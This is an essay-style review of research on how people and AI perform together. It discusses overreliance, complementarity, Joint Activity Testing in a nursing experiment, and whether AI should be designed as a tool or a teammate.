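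Participants made fewer trades with ExtendAI than with RecommendAI, and their portfolios were slightly better diversified. With ExtendAI they tended to improve the plan as a whole, whereas with RecommendAI they judged the suggestions one by one and had less sense of how each would affect the portfolio. But they found RecommendAI more insightful and easier to act on, and said it gave them more new ideas. Participants were about evenly split on which assistant they preferred.

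ExtendAI's small advantage may not come entirely from the AI. Some participants found that writing out their reasoning helped them think it through. Researchers could separate the effect of writing from the effect of the AI's feedback by asking another group to write a plan and then revise it with no feedback.

Participants who used RecommendAI also tended to blame it for unsatisfactory results, while those who used ExtendAI appeared to feel more ownership of their decisions. If this finding holds up, designers can change how responsible people feel by changing whether the person or the machine contributes first, without calling the machine a tool or a teammate.

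Zhang and Reicherts also report that people's overreliance on recommendations grew with repeated use, even when the sessions were short and spread out. Overreliance was worst on difficult decisions, where people most want help, because a recommendation did little to improve their understanding. These are good reasons to prefer process-oriented support while the AI makes many mistakes. But accepting a recommendation is an error only when the recommendation is wrong. As models improve, some of what these experiments count as overreliance will become sensible delegation, and people may resent having to write out a plan for a machine that could have solved the problem in seconds.

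### When the pair has to beat the better of the two

An aid can improve a person's performance and still leave the pair worse than the machine alone. This seems to have happened with the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study. Complementarity is the stricter standard, and requires people and AI together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Guerlain and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the technologists and their critic met it, because the experiment didn't have the critic solve the cases by itself.

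Earlier evidence on combining people and computers was discouraging. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022) proposed dividing the average performance of the combined system by that of a baseline, such as the person alone or the computer alone. A ratio of 1 means no improvement. Across 79 published results, the mean and median ratios were both about 1, and more than half of the studies found a decrease in performance. The largest improvement was 36%.

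The same work reports an experiment in which 100 programmers wrote software 27% faster with the help of GPT-3, an early large language model. Fifty people who couldn't program did about as well with GPT-3 as the programmers did, and at lower cost. Neither these people nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone, so they were strongly complementary. But this depended on GPT-3 being weak. A current model could probably write the software without help, and the person would then only need to say what the software should do.

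Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that how well people and AI perform together depends on the type of task. According to Tong's summary, they tend to do worse than AI alone on judgments and decisions, but better when they create content or formulate problems. One likely reason is that a decision often forces people to choose between their own answer and the machine's. Someone writing a report, however, can keep the machine's good paragraphs and rewrite the bad ones, so the result can be better than either would have produced alone.

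*Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* shows how large the loss can be on a decision task. Laboratory staff supervised an AI that looked for tubes containing the wrong patient's blood. They had 510 sets of electrolyte, urea and creatinine results.

| | AI supervised by staff | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 92.5% |
| Mislabeled samples caught | 73.7% | 90.6% |
| Correctly labeled samples passed | 88.6% | 94.5% |

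The staff's supervision made both kinds of error more common. The signal detection measure d′ fell from about 2.9 to about 1.8, which means the staff were worse than the machine at telling the two kinds of sample apart, not just stricter or more lenient. One likely explanation is that the AI could find patterns across several chemical measurements that people can't easily see, while the staff had little information that it lacked. This would be the redundant arrangement that Woods warned about, with one partner much weaker than the other.

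These figures don't show that a laboratory should let the AI act unchecked. The accuracy rates imply that about half the samples in the study were mislabeled, but very few are in ordinary work. If one tube in 1,000 were mislabeled, the AI alone would flag about 55 correctly labeled tubes for every mislabeled one. Someone would still have to decide which patients should give blood again, and could use information outside the test results, such as whether two patients in neighboring beds had their blood taken at the same time.

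*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence for complementarity as mixed and highly dependent on context, despite better models. It reports that in clinical settings, clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone if the clinicians have learned to question the AI's output and the system gives evidence for its answers. Clinicians may also have more to add than the laboratory staff did, since they can examine the patient.

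Gonzalez and colleagues say that people and AI do well together when their collaboration is "well calibrated" and the people understand when to rely on the AI. That is probably true, but researchers need to measure calibration separately from the result. Otherwise they can blame any failure on poor calibration after the fact. Defenders of CSE could make a similar mistake. They can fairly point out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions use end-to-end recommendations, so a poor average result is mostly evidence about that arrangement. But if they call every unsuccessful pair badly designed, no experiment could count against their view.

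Hautz and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory, in an emergency medicine trial. They randomly assigned groups of patients to diagnosis with or without a computerized decision support system, and each group's setting switched between the two conditions over several periods. The University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses* quotes Hautz as concluding that current AI "will not solve the problem of misdiagnosis". That conclusion is too broad for a trial of one system, since a different program, or the same program used at a different point in the consultation, might have helped. But the trial is a reason not to assume that doctors with a diagnostic aid will make better diagnoses.

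Gonzalez and colleagues argue that without complementarity an organization could rely on people or on AI alone. They leave out cost and the value of keeping staff in practice in case the machine fails. Because the non-programmers with GPT-3 were cheaper, they would have been worth employing even if professional programmers had done slightly better. So complementarity is a demanding test of joint performance on one task, but a joint system that fails it isn't necessarily badly designed.

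### Software incidents

Reports of real failures are a useful supplement to experiments, which usually give people a well-defined task and a machine that keeps working. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 incident reports in the VOID, a database of software failures, for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". The search found 459 reports, which Nash narrowed to 189 after coding them. Each report could show automation in several roles, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair, or forming part of the solution.

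People had to intervene to resolve about 142 of the 189 incidents that involved automation (75%). Nash also found that automation sometimes made an incident unexpectedly worse. These findings fit Dekker and Woods's criticism of the substitution myth, because engineers who automate a task still have to understand the automation well enough to fix the problems it causes.

The 75% figure is weak evidence of how reliable automation is, because the database contains only failures that became incidents. Suppose automation meets 10,000 faults in a year, corrects 9,900 of them, and lets 100 become incidents. If people resolve 75 of those, they intervene in 75% of incidents but in less than 1% of faults. The keyword search may also have missed incidents where automation wasn't mentioned or was described in other words.

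The study does show that human intervention is common in reported incidents. Companies therefore have reason to make their automation observable and directable, even if it handles nearly all faults by itself. An engineer who has to step in needs to know what the automation has already tried and how to stop it from trying again.

Nash recommends joint cognitive systems as the remedy and lists requirements for them, including that machines be predictable and directable. The incident data don't test this remedy. Researchers could begin to test it by recording, for each incident, whether engineers could see what the automation was doing and redirect it, and comparing how long recovery took. They would have to account for how difficult each incident was, because the hardest failures may be those in which nobody can see what is happening.

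### Comparing ways of designing

The experiments give decent evidence that the arrangement of people and machines affects what they do together. They give much less evidence that CSE's methods find better arrangements than other methods would. One research group built all three versions of the flight planner, so comparing them shows which features mattered but not whether another group, using its usual methods, would have built something worse. Johnson and colleagues entered their humanoid robot in a competition where teams also differed in skill and in their machines, so the results don't isolate the effect of the design method.

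A direct test would be expensive because it would need several design teams for each method. Suppose one team uses interdependence analysis to design infection software for a hospital, another team uses its ordinary methods, and 200 nurses try each system. This would compare the two systems precisely but not the two methods, because each method has been tried only once and one team may have had better designers. The teams would also need similar budgets, the same underlying AI, and equal time with nurses, since a CSE team might otherwise win just because it had spent longer watching the work.

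A smaller study could test whether the methods help designers foresee problems. Researchers could give several teams the same finished system and ask each team to predict, before any trial, in which cases people would perform worse with it and why. Layton and colleagues missed one such effect in their own flight planner. If teams that used interdependence analysis regularly caught effects that other teams missed, designers would have a good reason to use it, even before anyone had built and tested a dozen rival systems.

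## How can people and AI be tested as one system?

A hospital deciding whether to buy an infection program needs to know how its own nurses will do with that program, including when the program is wrong. It can't wait for researchers to compare a dozen rival designs, and developers rarely find out how people will do with their programs. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) says that many military systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check whether people do so. Testers also often overlook the possibility that a person will overrule the machine when it is right.

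Users can misjudge how AI affects their performance, so asking them can't replace a test. In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods describe this result in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). All three belong to Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory, which began developing a method called Joint Activity Testing in 2020.

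### The procedure

Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe the method as measuring how well people and machine perform together as the challenge to them increases. A hospital could apply it to infection software in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of challenge and a measure of joint performance. Challenge might be how misleading a patient's early signs are, and performance the share of infections that nurses and software catch in time.
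2. Collect cases that run from easy to very hard. Include some on which the AI does well, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it fails.
3. Have the people who would use the software work through the cases with it and without it.
4. Plot joint performance against challenge, with one line for each arrangement.

This method differs from an ordinary trial because testers choose cases by how well the AI does on them. If a program misleads nurses about one patient in 100, a trial with 200 random patients will include about two such cases, which is too few to learn how nurses react. Testers who deliberately choose such cases can learn something from ten patients.

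The laboratory calls the plot a Joint Performance Graph. According to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, the graph can also show how a system trades efficiency against accuracy as the work gets harder. For example, nurses might keep catching every infection only by spending twice as long on each chart, and a graph of accuracy alone would not show the extra time.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

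*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, the ability to adapt and keep performing past those limits. The invented figures below show the percentage of emergencies that two joint systems catch at five levels of challenge.

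| Level of challenge | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 |
| 2 | 97 | 90 |
| 3 | 95 | 87 |
| 4 | 60 | 83 |
| 5 | 25 | 78 |

System A is brittle. Its line on the graph stays almost flat and then drops steeply, while B's slopes gently throughout. A hospital that stopped testing at level 3 would buy A and then catch one emergency in four on its worst nights.

A gentle slope suggests graceful extensibility but doesn't prove it. Woods uses the term for people bringing in new resources and changing their priorities, as an emergency department does after a disaster with many casualties. System B's performance may decline slowly because its nurses call in colleagues from the next ward, or only because its software has a wide margin for error. Both would produce the same line, so testers have to record what people did as well as the scores. Woods suggests measuring saturation, which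 is how much of its capacity to respond a system has already used. A ward with every nurse at a bedside may have a perfect score and still fail if one more patient needs help. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) judged that measures of this kind were still at an early stage.

Morey and Rayo also want the graph to help people anticipate situations that nobody tested. This seems reasonable for a system like B, but brittle systems, which a hospital most needs to know about, are the hardest to extrapolate. A's first three results fall by only a point or two per level, so someone who had only those might predict about 93% at level 4, when the actual result is 60%. The graph can show a sharp drop like this only if some of the test cases lie beyond the point where it happens.

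### 462 participants and ten patients

The laboratory's largest published test appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. It had 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

Each participant monitored patients remotely, using ten historical cases from intensive care. A display always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it:

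- nothing;
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations that highlighted the data most relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants then rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted higher concern as better for emergency patients and lower concern as better for the others. To quantify the AI's effect, they compared the change in concern with how well participants had told the two groups apart without AI.

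As an invented example, suppose unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of 4 points. If a correct prediction raises their concern about an emergency from 7 to 9.4, they have done 60% better, because the 2.4-point change is 60% of the gap. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 3, they have done 100% worse, because they are no more worried about this patient than they normally are about a stable one. The loss exceeds 100% if their concern falls below 3.

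Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The scale may explain part of the difference between the gains and the losses. In the invented example, concern about an emergency can rise by only 3 points but fall by as many as 7. But a nurse who rates a patient 7 will probably go to the bedside anyway, so a rise to 9.4 may change nothing, whereas a fall to 3 may mean that nobody goes. The experiment recorded ratings rather than actions, so the percentages could understate the damage to what nurses do.

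Neither the participants nor the AI did better on every case, so in principle each could have helped the other. The algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses found easy. But when participants saw a misleading prediction for one of those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse, so the pair lost the nurses' advantage.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State News that it "swept everything else away". This casts some doubt on the laboratory's own design advice, in which Jalaeian and colleagues recommend displays that let people discover when a machine's interpretation doesn't match the world. Participants could see the patient's vital signs, and sometimes annotations that didn't support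 the prediction, but they still followed it. A defender of the advice could answer that a solid red bar is far too prominent. The laboratory could test this by showing the prediction less prominently, or only after participants had given their own rating.

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that the AI changed how participants thought, and that participants weren't being lazy or consciously handing over the decision. They base this on participants' failure to reliably recognize when a prediction was right or wrong, but someone who deliberately treated the prediction as good evidence and averaged it with their own view would show the same pattern. The effect of the annotations supports their argument better, because an annotation gives no answer to copy. Recordings of participants thinking aloud, like those of the pilots in Layton and colleagues' flight planner study, might show which explanation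 is right.

The basic pattern also appears outside this laboratory, among physicians. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* cites a study of hospital cases in which systematically biased AI recommendations made physicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI gave explanations.

### Why an average can look good

The researchers object to reducing a test to its average score. A short calculation, which is not in their article, shows how much an average can hide. Take the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and suppose that every prediction is either fully correct or fully misleading. If the AI misleads in a share *p* of cases, the average change is

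60(1 − *p*) − 108*p*

The average stays positive until the AI misleads in about 36% of cases (*p* = 60/168). If it misled in 10%, the hospital could report an average improvement of about 43%, even though nurses would do worse on 100 of every 1,000 patients than they would have without the AI. Most real predictions fall between the two extremes, so the exact threshold isn't reliable.

The calculation also assumes that a loss matters no more than a gain of the same size. If a loss mattered ten times as much, the threshold would fall from 36% to about 5%.

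To avoid the problem, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) proposes reporting people's scores separately for the items the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose an AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a person working alone gets 80% right in both groups. With the AI's help, the person gets 95% right where the AI is right and 30% right where it is wrong. Their total rises from 800 to 885, even though their correct answers on the 100 questions the AI gets wrong fall from 80 to 30. The new total is also lower than the 900 the AI would have scored alone.

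Separate scores can't entirely replace an average, though, because the right choice also depends on how often the AI is wrong, as it did with the flight planner. Joint Activity Testing doesn't measure this, because it includes more bad predictions than a ward would see. The hospital can estimate the error rate cheaply by running the AI alone on a large set of records.

### How much the nursing experiment can support

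Twelve licensed nurses are too few to establish whether experience protects people from misleading predictions. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and the three researchers say in AI Frontiers that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But most participants were undergraduates, and a nurse with twenty years in intensive care may be harder to sway.

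The use of past cases matters more because participants couldn't examine the patient, order another test or call a colleague, as nurses do when a chart is puzzling. The experiment could therefore reveal brittleness, but it gave people little chance to show graceful extensibility. Conditions on real wards can also be worse than in the laboratory. The National Academies describe an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand.

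The experiment tested one kind of aid, a custom-built display that rates a patient or highlights data. A nurse couldn't question it, as one can question a language model. Participants also saw only ten patients, so they had little time to learn where the aid failed. More practice might help, but probably not automatically. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the same success rates had held for their own attempts, that chance would have been worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than the value did. Whether the tool failed on simple or complex diagrams made no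 significant difference. This experiment measured reliance rather than joint performance, so it isn't an independent trial of the Ohio State method.

Most of the published evidence for the method comes from the people who invented it. CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing* describes a poster showing that the laboratory had applied it in four domains by October 2021. The underlying idea has spread further, since DARPA's *EDGE* program is looking for ways to measure and test interfaces that help operators adapt in abnormal situations, but this doesn't show that the test works. Morey, Rayo and Woods report that every test they have run found significant vulnerabilities. Every system they examined may have had them, but a buyer also needs to know whether the test can tell a dangerous system from an acceptable one. Researchers could check this by testing several systems before hospitals adopt them, then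 seeing whether those with the steepest falls in performance later have the most serious incidents.

They also admit that the method is slow, expensive and dependent on expert planning, and they are writing software and a guide to simplify it. Simulations cost less. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. The AI classified roads faster than the human, but its performance varied more with the terrain. They kept the technical performance constant and changed only how the human and AI worked together, such as whether the human approved the AI's classifications or the AI could override the human's. These changes significantly affected the results, and the results of mixed arrangements didn't simply fall between those of the human alone and the AI alone. Using a larger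 map also changed how some arrangements compared.

But the simulated humans followed rules that the modelers wrote, such as growing more suspicious after a run of clear roads. A simulated nurse would be swayed by a red bar only if someone had programmed that response. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) sensibly proposes that developers screen an AI alone, use simulated people for quick design changes, and save real participants for systems close to deployment. A serious fault found that late, though, may be expensive to fix.

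### Could both camps use the same test?

A defender of the tool view could accept this procedure, because comparing people with and without an instrument is an ordinary way to evaluate it, and none of the four steps requires calling the AI a colleague. The nursing result is more of a problem for that view. The AI never acted and participants made every judgment themselves, so they had all the control that Shneiderman asks for, yet their judgment still got much worse when the prediction was wrong. Shneiderman could fairly call the display a bad tool, but users' control over the decision was not enough to prevent these errors.

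Supporters of the teammate view could accept the procedure too. McCarthy, one of them, thinks the laboratory's way of testing is likely to be valuable whatever perspective a designer holds. Others would want to measure more. The National Academies include communication, coordination and trust among the measures of a team. They cite a study in which an AI communicated less proactively than human teammates, and over time the people on its team became less proactive too. A test in which people work through ten cases alone can't detect that kind of change. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure what people learn, their sense of control, and how well the pair recovers from misunderstandings.

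All of these measures fit on the same graph, but the camps may score them differently. Suppose the infection software pages a doctor before the nurse has seen the alert, and the patient recovers. Both camps would record an infection caught in time. A supporter of teaming might also give the software credit on a measure of teamwork for backing up a busy nurse. A strict defender of the tool view would count paging the doctor as a failure on a measure of human control.

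## Does the joint view turn back into the tool view or the teammate view?

A hospital can't use a joint performance test to decide whether software that pages a doctor by itself has done well or overstepped, because that depends on the role the software is supposed to play. Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods took up this question in their 2005 book, which calls for a principled position on the role of technology in relation to its operator. The positions they and their followers took are therefore a fair test of whether the joint view is really a third one. Their writing sometimes resembles Shneiderman's and sometimes Cooke's.

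### The staff member and the stethoscope

In 1985 Woods contrasted two ideas of a consultant. In the first, the consultant takes over a problem that is too hard for the person who has it. When a family doctor refers a patient to a surgeon, for instance, authority and responsibility usually both pass to the surgeon. In the second, which Woods preferred, the person with the problem stays "in charge" and the consultant provides information, working "more as a staff member".

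Both camps could claim this description. Shneiderman wants a person in charge. Cooke doesn't think a machine teammate has to be in control, and she could point out that staff members belong to teams. Woods recommended two kinds of machine, a critic that comments on a user's plan and a graphic display that serves as a "looking glass" through which the user views the problem. A doctor choosing a dose might get a warning from a critic that the drug will strain the patient's kidneys, or might see the kidney results plotted against the dose and notice the danger unaided. The critic behaves a little like a colleague and the display is plainly an instrument, but Woods recommended both because they help a person formulate a problem and evaluate a plan. Here the joint view doesn't seem to depend on whether the machine is a tool or a teammate.

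By 2005 the joint view was less neutral about the artifact's role. Hollnagel and Woods adopted the philosopher Don Ihde's distinction between two relations people can have with an artifact. In an embodiment relation, the artifact extends the user's body and amplifies what the user can do. In a hermeneutic relation, it interprets the world for the user, who then experiences the artifact rather than the world behind it.

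A nurse who listens to a patient's chest through a stethoscope has an embodiment relation with it. The nurse attends to the lungs, hardly notices the instrument, and can move it to follow up a faint crackle. A nurse who reads "infection risk 72%" on a screen has a hermeneutic relation with the software. The nurse can't tell from the number alone whether it is wrong. Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods warn that an operator in this position may have only shallow knowledge that depends on how the display presents things. They expected the problem to grow, because people are more likely to use a computer as an interpreter the more sophisticated it is. They explicitly say that CSE should aim for the embodiment relation.

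Their reason comes from control theory. To keep a process steady, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it may face, a condition known as requisite variety. An artifact that amplifies its user adds its own responses to the user's, so together they can handle more kinds of disturbance. For example, stability control can brake each wheel separately, which a driver can't do with one pedal.

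The joint view is close to the tool view, since Shneiderman also wants machines that amplify people, but the tests differ. Shneiderman asks whether the person previews, starts and manages the action, while Hollnagel and Woods ask how the person perceives the world through the machine. The display in the Ohio State nursing experiment passes Shneiderman's test, because the software never acted, but fails Hollnagel and Woods's, because a red bar stood in for the patient. Stability control brakes single wheels before anyone could preview the action, so it fails Shneiderman's test, but it passes the other because the driver still feels the road through the car. Shneiderman would probably allow it anyway, as he allows a camera that steadies its own image. Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book also offers a better basis than Shneiderman's view for answering Rayo's objection that "tool" hides a machine's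 effect on its user's thinking, because the hermeneutic relation is such an effect.

The preference for embodiment fits current AI badly, though. A program that predicts infections or summarizes a patient's chart interprets the world for its user, which is why hospitals buy it. Sometimes the program does this better than its user could with amplified senses. For example, the AI that looked for mislabeled blood samples was more accurate alone than with staff supervising it. If joint performance is what matters, a designer should choose an interpreting program whenever it gives the better result, even if staff lose direct contact with the samples.

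So embodiment makes more sense as a hypothesis than as the purpose of a whole field. The hypothesis would be that people who stay in direct contact with a process cope better when something unexpected happens. The nursing experiment gives it a little support. Annotations pointed participants to data they could see for themselves, and misleading annotations did less harm than misleading predictions. But good annotations also helped less than good predictions, so a hospital with a very accurate program might reasonably prefer the interpreter.

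### The ten challenges

Woods has also leaned strongly toward the teammate view. Christoffersen and Woods complain about "uncooperative" machines and want to turn them into team players. Bade reports that Woods's "First Law of Cooperative Systems", in the 2006 volume of cases, is that it isn't cooperation if either party does it all. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest version of this idea.

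Klein and colleagues begin by saying that people who work together must be able to predict and redirect one another, and must maintain common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Most importantly, they enter into a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement to make coordination easier and prevent it from breaking down. It commits people to repair misunderstandings they notice, to give up some short-term aims for longer-term ones, and to signal before they drop out. They also have to keep renewing it, as they do in conversation by taking turns and looking interested.

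Traffic shows how little the parties need to have in common. Drivers on a highway want only to complete their own journeys safely, but they still follow the rules of the road and expect others to. A driver who is rushing someone to the hospital may break those rules and turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car is no longer predictable.

The ten challenges apply these ideas to machines, which Klein and colleagues call agents. To be a team player, an agent must:

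1. enter into a Basic Compact, which includes accepting the joint goals and its own role, and saying when it can't continue;
2. model what the other participants intend and whether they are having trouble;
3. be predictable, and be able to predict others;
4. be directable;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
6. notice and interpret other people's signals, such as a pause or a sudden rush;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
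8. plan together with others, a step at a time, instead of delivering a complete plan;
9. help direct attention to what matters without burying people in messages;
10. help keep down the cost of coordinating.

Ice on an aircraft's wing illustrates several of these. If ice reduces the lift on one side, the automation can correct for it invisibly, so the crew may notice nothing until the automation nears its limit. They then have to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to fly. A human copilot struggling with the ice would probably have mentioned it. Engineers usually respond by adding an alarm, but an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early, when it is a nuisance, or too late.

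Klein and colleagues didn't think a machine could fully enter into the kind of compact that people have. They expected future agents to take part as a young child or a novice does, taking things literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuance. The comparison is dated because language models now handle conversation and nuance far better than anything available in 2004. But fluency doesn't meet the first and fifth challenges, because a program that can write "I'm having trouble" is a team player only if it writes this when it is having trouble.

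The second challenge calls for machines that model people. In their 2005 book, published a year after the article, Hollnagel and Woods say that artifacts are not good models of their users and probably won't become so for the foreseeable future. They conclude that interfaces which adapt to the user will work only in narrow, well-understood settings. Woods co-wrote both the article and the book. The two positions are compatible, since the article sets out challenges for research, but a designer in 2005 would have had trouble knowing whether to build such a machine.

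Klein and colleagues also ask for things that nobody would ask of an equal. Agents must conform to their operators' needs, not the other way around. People should be able to set "policies", which are limits on an agent's behavior that hold whether or not the agent cooperates. Expecting cooperation and also enforcing limits is not contradictory, since employers expect a new cashier to be honest and still lock the safe. But these requirements suggest that Klein and colleagues rely more on control than on the compact when it matters most. They say they are walking a fine line between machines that emulate human abilities and machines that extend them.

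### A standard or a status?

Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that machines could not serve as teammates. The six conditions they set for a teammate, which McCarthy lists, look a lot like the requirements Klein and colleagues had set for a team player.

| Groom and Nass: teammates must | Nearest requirement in Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Share mental models | Maintain common ground and model what others intend |
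| Share a common goal | Accept the joint goals and negotiate changes to them |
| Put the group's needs before their own | Relax short-term goals for longer-term ones |
| See interdependence as positive | Be willing to bear the costs of coordinating |
| Know and fulfill their roles | Understand and accept their roles |
| Trust each other | No direct counterpart, though predictability is related |

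Five of the six conditions have a fairly close counterpart. Groom and Nass saw the conditions as a reason to look for other ways to organize people and machines, while Klein and colleagues treated theirs as a research program. On this evidence, the criticism that the joint view imitates human teams seems sound.

Defenders can reply that "team player" refers to a standard of coordination, without implying anything about the machine's status. Ordinary speech also separates coordinating well from being a member of a team. A surgeon who never tells the nurses what is coming next is a member of the team but a poor team player. A car's fuel light isn't a member of any team, but unlike the surgeon it gives advance notice, warning the driver while there is still time to find a gas station.

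We can test this reply by trying to restate each challenge as something an observer could check without deciding what sort of thing the machine is. Most of the challenges can be restated this way. An observer can check whether the crew learned about the ice in time to act, whether a supervisor could stop the software from splitting an airspace sector, and how many messages controllers had to read in an hour. Even the challenge of modeling other people can be restated as whether the software holds back minor suggestions during an emergency.

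Accepting a joint goal is harder to restate, because nobody has a good test of whether a machine accepts anything. Drivers on a highway keep to the compact without caring about one another's destinations, so a machine might keep to it without holding anyone else's goal. It would have to show what objective it is working toward, change that objective when an authorized person tells it to, and signal when it can't continue. This makes the compact more like a protocol, which is less inspiring than the original idea but is something engineers could build and testers could check.

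The reply therefore works for most of the list, provided its defenders give up the demand for acceptance. It also weakens the charge of imitation, because a machine can meet a standard of coordination in ways that no person could. The operators of the humanoid robot saw a green virtual arm in the position that the real arm was about to take. A human colleague can say "I'm about to reach for the hose", but can't show an image of their arm already there. Designers who only copied good colleagues would probably never have thought of the virtual arm.

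### Two cognitive agents

Other researchers have adopted the terms of CSE and still treat AI as a teammate. Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, set out a framework of "human-AI joint cognitive systems". (HCAI is human-centered AI, the approach Shneiderman also defends.) They combine Hollnagel and Woods's theory with Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how a person perceives a situation, understands it and predicts what will happen next.

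Their joint system consists of two cognitive agents, a human and an AI, that collaborate through an interface. They model the AI on the human, giving it the same stages of information processing. The two agents share situation awareness, goals, trust, decisions and control, but the human leads and has ultimate authority.

Xu and Gao apply this to cars. Drivers of partly automated cars now spend much of their time supervising the automation, a role Xu and Gao reasonably call unsustainable. They propose that the driver and the car drive together, passing tasks back and forth as conditions change and sharing responsibilities and even intentions. The human would keep final control in an emergency. For a fully self-driving car, that human could be a remote operator.

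This is openly the teammate view, expressed in the vocabulary of CSE. The paper says that the framework represents human-AI teaming, that it promotes AI to a "qualified" teammate, and that researchers should "mimic" mature human teamwork. The framework also revives the model that CSE began by rejecting. Hollnagel had attacked the model of the operator as an information processor on one side of an interface, and this framework puts an information processor on each side.

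The insistence on human authority comes from the tool view. It can be consistent with the teammate view, since human teams have captains. But an emergency is a bad time to rely on that authority. If a motorcycle cuts in and the car has half a second to brake, a driver who needs a full second to react can't exercise final control. Authority over whether to use the automation on a wet road at all would be more useful to the driver.

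Xu (2025) is more cautious in a later chapter, *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, where he calls AI a "potential collaborator", depending on how capable it is. He cites Shneiderman's worry that the idea of teaming could lead people to lose control, and answers that humans must therefore keep their leadership and the final decision. He also adopts Shneiderman's two axes of automation and human control. But he says that people and AI can both initiate actions, the point on which Shneiderman and the defenders of teaming disagree most clearly.

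Xu has stated the requirement that Shneiderman wants but hasn't shown how a designer could meet it when the machine acts first. Giving people the final decision may also achieve less than either hopes, because participants in the nursing experiment made every decision themselves and still followed misleading predictions.

McCarthy combines the views more carefully, because he keeps the joint researchers' measures apart from the teammate metaphor. A 2019 study he cites, by Duros and colleagues, shows why they can be separated. Chemists predicted certain properties of compounds correctly about 66% of the time, and a machine about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided the data that the machine gathered, accuracy rose to about 76%. Supporters of the tool view can say that the chemists were directing an instrument, and supporters of teaming can say that two partners had pooled their strengths,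 but the measured accuracy is the same under either description.

His argument for preferring the teammate metaphor is weaker. He says people have worked in teams for about 200,000 years, so it is natural to assume that machines will need human team skills. But our ancestors were making stone tools more than two million years before that, so if the length of our experience decides the matter, it favors the tool metaphor. Experience with human colleagues might also lead people to expect a machine to do things it doesn't.

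McCarthy's better argument is that people will treat intelligent machines socially whatever designers call them. He cites research in which people were polite even to very basic computers. Designers can use this tendency, for instance by programming a medication reminder to interrupt politely, or try to dampen it, perhaps by giving a robot the shape of an animal instead of a person. This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the machine being a teammate, and Shneiderman could follow it too.

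### Does the word change what people do?

If designers can treat a label like the color of an alarm, they need to know what the label does. Nass had studied this long before he and Groom wrote their conditions. *Can computers be teammates?* (1996) describes an experiment with 56 people that separated two ingredients of a human team, shared identity (such as a team name) and interdependence (each member's success depends on how the whole team does). Among people, a badge with the team's name can be enough to make members' messages more persuasive to one another. With the computer, only interdependence produced the effects of being on a team. This fits the joint view because it suggests that how the work is arranged matters more than what anyone calls the machine. However, the experiment was small and used computers from the mid-1990s.

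Newer studies find that the word has some effect of its own. *What's in a Name* reports a survey and two experiments on the roles of teammate, support and tool. The survey covered 751 employees in the United States who used AI at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to attribute more agency to it, such as the ability to set goals, and more conscious experience, such as feelings.

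In the first experiment, undergraduates read about a newcomer to their team. The newcomer was either an AI or a human, in the role of either "teammate" or "support", and the work setting also varied. Calling the AI a "teammate" instead of a "support" raised its perceived agency from 4.35 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). It made no clear difference to perceived conscious experience. In the second experiment, every newcomer was an AI, and only its role varied, between "teammate" and "tool". Calling it a "teammate" raised both perceived agency and perceived conscious experience.

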